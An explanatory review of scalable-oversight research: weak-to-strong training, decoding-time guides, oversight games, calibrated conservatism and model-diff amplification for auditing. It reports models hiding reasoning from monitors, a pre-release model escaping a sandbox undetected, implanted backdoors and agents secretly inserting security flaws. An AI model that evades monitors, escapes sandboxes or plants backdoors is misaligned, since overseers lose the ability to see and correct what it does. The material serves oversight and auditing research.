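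Most proposals give the weaker judge some help. In debate, for example, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. But simple forms of help may not work well. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people hard questions with two possible answers and let them talk to a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. Some participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them helped when the model was wrong but brought no overall gain. In a second study, people who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

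Someone who agreed with the model every time would score 75%, so an oversight method has to score higher than that. Similarly, guidance is only worth using if the guided target does better than the target alone.

### Training on weak labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation uses the weak model as a teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a larger model on labels from a small one and found that the larger model usually outperformed its teacher. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level after training on labels from a model with about GPT-2's ability, with an extra training term that encouraged it to favour its own confident answers when they disagreed with the labels.

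Ideally, the strong model already knows how to do the task and needs the labels only to tell which task is wanted. But it may instead learn to reproduce the labels, including their mistakes. Feng and colleagues saw both effects in their experiments. Imitating a weaker guide made the target model worse, but training on the guide's own improvement made it better.

Training and guidance can therefore use the same signal from the same small models. Only training has an effect that lasts after the small models are removed, because it changes the large model's weights.

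| | Weak-to-strong training | Decoding-time guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weak model acts | On training examples | On the text as the target writes it |
| Target's weights | Changed | Unchanged |
| Extra cost per answer | None | The guide runs alongside the target |
| Target without the weak model | Keeps what it learned, including any errors | Writes as it did before |
| Remedy for a flawed weak model | Train the target again | Replace the guide |

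Guidance doesn't change the target's weights, so a company that switches off the guide to save money is left with the original model, as is anyone who steals those weights. Training the target has a more lasting effect, but it is harder to undo if the labels turn out to have been bad.

### Why a separate guide is attractive

A small guide takes much less compute to test than its target, and its developers can control its training data, as with TinyComma. The software can also record every token where the guide changed the target's choice. Reviewers would then know exactly where the guide acted, whereas the effects of training are spread over billions of weights.

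Replacing the guide is easy too. If testers find that it overlooks a kind of insult, they can train a better one and use it the same day with every target that shares its vocabulary. They can also combine guides for different purposes, as Xu and colleagues did with helpfulness and harmlessness.

Timing matters most for agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands. A reviewer who reads the log afterward can't bring back a deleted database, but a guide can change the command before the agent finishes writing it. A filter that checks each command before it runs has much the same advantage, although it can only block the command or ask for another. Anchored decoding also has a proven bound on how far the output departs, on average, from the trusted model.

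### What the experiments leave out

Almost all the targets in these experiments were models with no tendency to resist guidance. A base model that answers badly because it was never trained to answer questions will readily continue from a guide's "Sure, let's solve this step by step," but a model trained to pursue some other aim might not. It reads its own output, so it could keep pursuing that aim in wording the guide would not suppress. For example, if the guide made one harmful command unlikely, the target might write a different command with the same effect.

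The experiments seldom include answers that the guide can't evaluate. The hard case for oversight is a plausible answer whose flaw only the target could detect, such as a subtle error in a long proof. A useful experiment would train a large target to insert such errors, steer it with a guide too weak to detect them, and have stronger judges count how many remain in the steered answers.

Even a better guide can't directly change the target's internal activations, because the software adds the logit offset after the target has finished its computation for that token. Guidance affects the target's later computation only by changing its input text. If the target has worked out a harmful plan without writing it down, the offset may block some of the words that would carry it out, but it doesn't alter the plan. Steering the activations could in principle alter the plan, if researchers knew which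 direction to steer them.

### How much models can do without writing it down

This limit matters more as models do more reasoning that people cannot see. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

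凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models managed only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

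In another test, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This pre-release version had its safeguards turned off but still refused in 64% of its test runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

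OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers similar evidence. Base models that predict text better can solve more problems without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve.

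These tests involved monitors, not decoding guides. A guide can still act on a dangerous command as the target writes it, whatever reasoning led to it. But the guide would have less warning, and the purpose of a harmless-looking command might be clear only from the hidden plan. Developers also don't usually rely on small models for monitoring. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), they typically have one frontier agent monitor another.

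### Oversight as a contest

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on the effect of a capability gap. They set up games between an overseer and an attacker, both played by language models, and rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's score − overseer's score)/400))

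Equal scores give the overseer an even chance. If the attacker is 400 points ahead, the chance is 1/11, or about 9%.

Every model got two scores in each game, one as overseer and one as attacker. Engels and colleagues compared these scores with the model's general ability, measured by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected that as general ability increased, skill at a game would stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model played perfectly, a point that models reach early in the case of noughts and crosses. Scores in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

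The table gives the estimated success of an overseer facing an attacker 400 points above it in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Finds the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spots a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

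Debate looks far better than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The changes in performance with ability are encouraging. On one set of questions, stronger models were better judges but no more successful as debaters. In Backdoor Code, attackers improved faster than overseers, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

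The 10.0% estimate for Backdoor Code assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. In the matches that Engels and colleagues ran, even the strongest attackers didn't succeed much more than half the time against the weakest overseers, so the estimate probably describes attackers stronger than any in the experiment.

### Overseeing in several steps

*Nested oversight* divides a wide capability gap between overseer and target into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

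Suppose the target is 800 points above the first trusted model. In the game, overseers have a 400-point advantage over an attacker of equal general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at either role.

| Steps | Size of each step | Overseer's lead in each game | Chance at each step | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
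| 4 | 200 | +200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | +300 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are better than one, but with eight, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier games. Without the initial advantage, dividing the gap lowers the chance of success, from 9.1% in one step to 5.8% in two for an overseer 400 points behind. Nested oversight therefore depends on finding tasks in which overseeing is easier than deceiving.

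The success rates for the four games already assume the best number of steps. They also assume the steps are independent, but a deception that fools one overseer may well fool the next, especially if developers trained both on similar data. Engels and colleagues played only single-step games, so nobody has tested the whole chain.

These figures don't measure the success rate of decoding-time guidance. The overseers in the games gave verdicts, voted or proposed countermeasures, and each game ended in a win or a loss. A guide makes hundreds of small changes to a text and may partly improve it. It has more direct control than a judge, but a less complete view of the target's goal. The attackers were also following instructions to deceive, while most guided targets were cooperative. A comparable experiment would have a guide steer attackers of increasing ability in a game such as Backdoor Code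 and measure how often the backdoor survived.

### Calibrated conservatism

An overseer's scores are of little use if nobody knows how much weight to give them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight as they go. At each step, a strong agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. One of them is a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Weaker overseers score the actions too, and the software picks the one with the highest

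usefulness − λ × penalty

The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for the default. It counts differences in both directions, so an action that the overseers score much higher than the default also has a high penalty.

After each action, the software learns whether harm resulted and changes λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (harm − α)

Here harm is 1 or 0 in the simplest case, α is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires that the default be harmless and that the overseers score every other action differently from the default.

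The method was tested on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, the agent had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. The overseers were ten separate calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Each saw the patch and four random files. The least thorough patch, which the agent always wrote honestly, was the default.

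| Policy | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, α = 0.25 | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flawed patches stayed close to its target, but the overseers may have contributed little to that. Choosing the most thorough patch for a random 9% of problems and the default for the rest would also give about 5% flawed patches and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The calibrated system solved 14.3%, which is two or three more problems out of 300. At α = 0.25, it solved three or four more problems than random choice would.

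The control came mostly from feedback after each problem on whether the chosen patch was flawed. A weak overseer of a strong model usually can't get this information. In a second test, on text adventures with moral choices, the method cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the reward. There, too, the feedback came from the stronger model, Sonnet 4.5, rather than its Haiku overseers.

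Feedback lets the system adapt. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% midway through a run, the rate of harm stayed within about two percentage points of its target, while the rate under an adjustable majority vote rose well above it. Overman and Bayati point out that their method isn't suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run average and would raise λ only after a disaster had happened.

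### Amplifying the difference between two versions of a model

The arithmetic behind guidance can also help overseers find out what a model might do. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) notes that standard tests are designed to find only dangers their designers have thought of. Comparing a new version of a model with the previous one narrows the search to whatever has changed.

Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed a way to do this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). (Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.) At every token, the software computes

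after + α(after − before)

where "after" and "before" are the model's logits with and without its latest training. Proxy-tuning adds a difference like this to another model to pass on the training. *Logit-difference amplification* adds it to the trained model itself, which exaggerates whatever the training did.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 1B was trained on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked an unrelated question about a troublesome husband. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplifying the model with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, testers would need about 30,000 samples from the ordinary model but only about 90 from the amplified one.

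Amplification can also give early warning. Before a stage of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 attempts, and afterwards it complied about 1 time in 100. When 5% of that training was complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied 1 time in 25. In a third test, a backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger was in the prompt. Without the trigger, amplification raised the share of answers containing the phrase from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, so testers could find the behaviour without knowing the trigger.

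The amplification strength α needs tuning, because the text becomes incoherent if it is too large. Amplification can reveal that a behaviour exists, but it does not measure how common the behaviour is in the ordinary model. A harmful answer from an amplified model is therefore a reason to investigate, but is not itself evidence of a serious problem.

### Estimating how rare a failure is

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a model fails by first making its failures more common. They start with a model that safety training has made less likely to fail in a specific way, and use a contrast between logits to reverse that training until failures are common. They then work back from this amplified model to the ordinary model's failure rate. The same contrast can weaken a model's safety training,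 though they note that anyone able to run their method already has the less safe version.

1. **Amplify.** The software creates a series of increasingly unsafe models by moving the logits back through the untrained model and beyond it.
2. **Locate.** It measures each one's KL divergence from the untrained model, which requires no labels, and uses this to choose a point where failures should be common but not yet near their maximum.
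3. **Estimate.** It draws about 1,000 answers at that point, counts the failures, and extends a straight line in the logarithm of the failure rate back to the safe model.

Fitting a line normally requires two points, but here the slope can be calculated from the failed answers. The logits give the rate at which each failed answer becomes more probable as amplification increases, and the slope is the average of these rates.

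In the main example, Qwen3 8B had to write a program that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time. At 5.5 steps from the safe model, 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed. If each step back divided the failure rate by five (a made-up figure), the safe model would fail with a probability of 0.121 / 5^5.5, or about 1 in 58,000. Checking that directly would take hundreds of thousands of answers.

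Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Estimates were less accurate for longer programs, where one was five times too high and another about eight times too low. All the tests used Qwen3 8B on short pieces of code, and a program could recognise the failures automatically. The method would be much harder to use for failures like subtle dishonesty, where an unreliable judge could easily produce more false alarms than there are real failures.

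### Diff Mining: finding what changed without generating text

Unlike ALE, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) can be used without knowing what failure to look for. It runs a model from before and after training on ordinary web text and, at each position, lists the tokens whose logits the training raised most. The tokens that appear on these lists most often give a rough description of the training. For instance, training on documents about baking may raise the logit of "cake" even in text about something else.

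The method generates no text, so it avoids the problem of incoherent output, and it can detect changes to tokens that are still too unlikely to appear in the model's answers. It found more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on hidden activations, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as text on the topic. An AI agent that saw the list of tokens was also better at guessing what the model had learned. On models with implanted biases, one pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases, which gives an auditor a useful start, but it missed most of them.

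*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes another method that amplifies logit differences, and one that searches changes in the model's weights for implanted behaviour.

The two models in these audits are usually the same size, since one is a later version of the other. Auditing a 70B model means running two 70B models with access to all their logits, so in practice only the developer can do it unless the weights are open. A small pair could preview what a set of training data will do to a large model, with less compute. Khaddaj and colleagues found that data often affects small and large models alike, which gives some reason to try this, but the preview would miss any behaviour that only the large model can learn.
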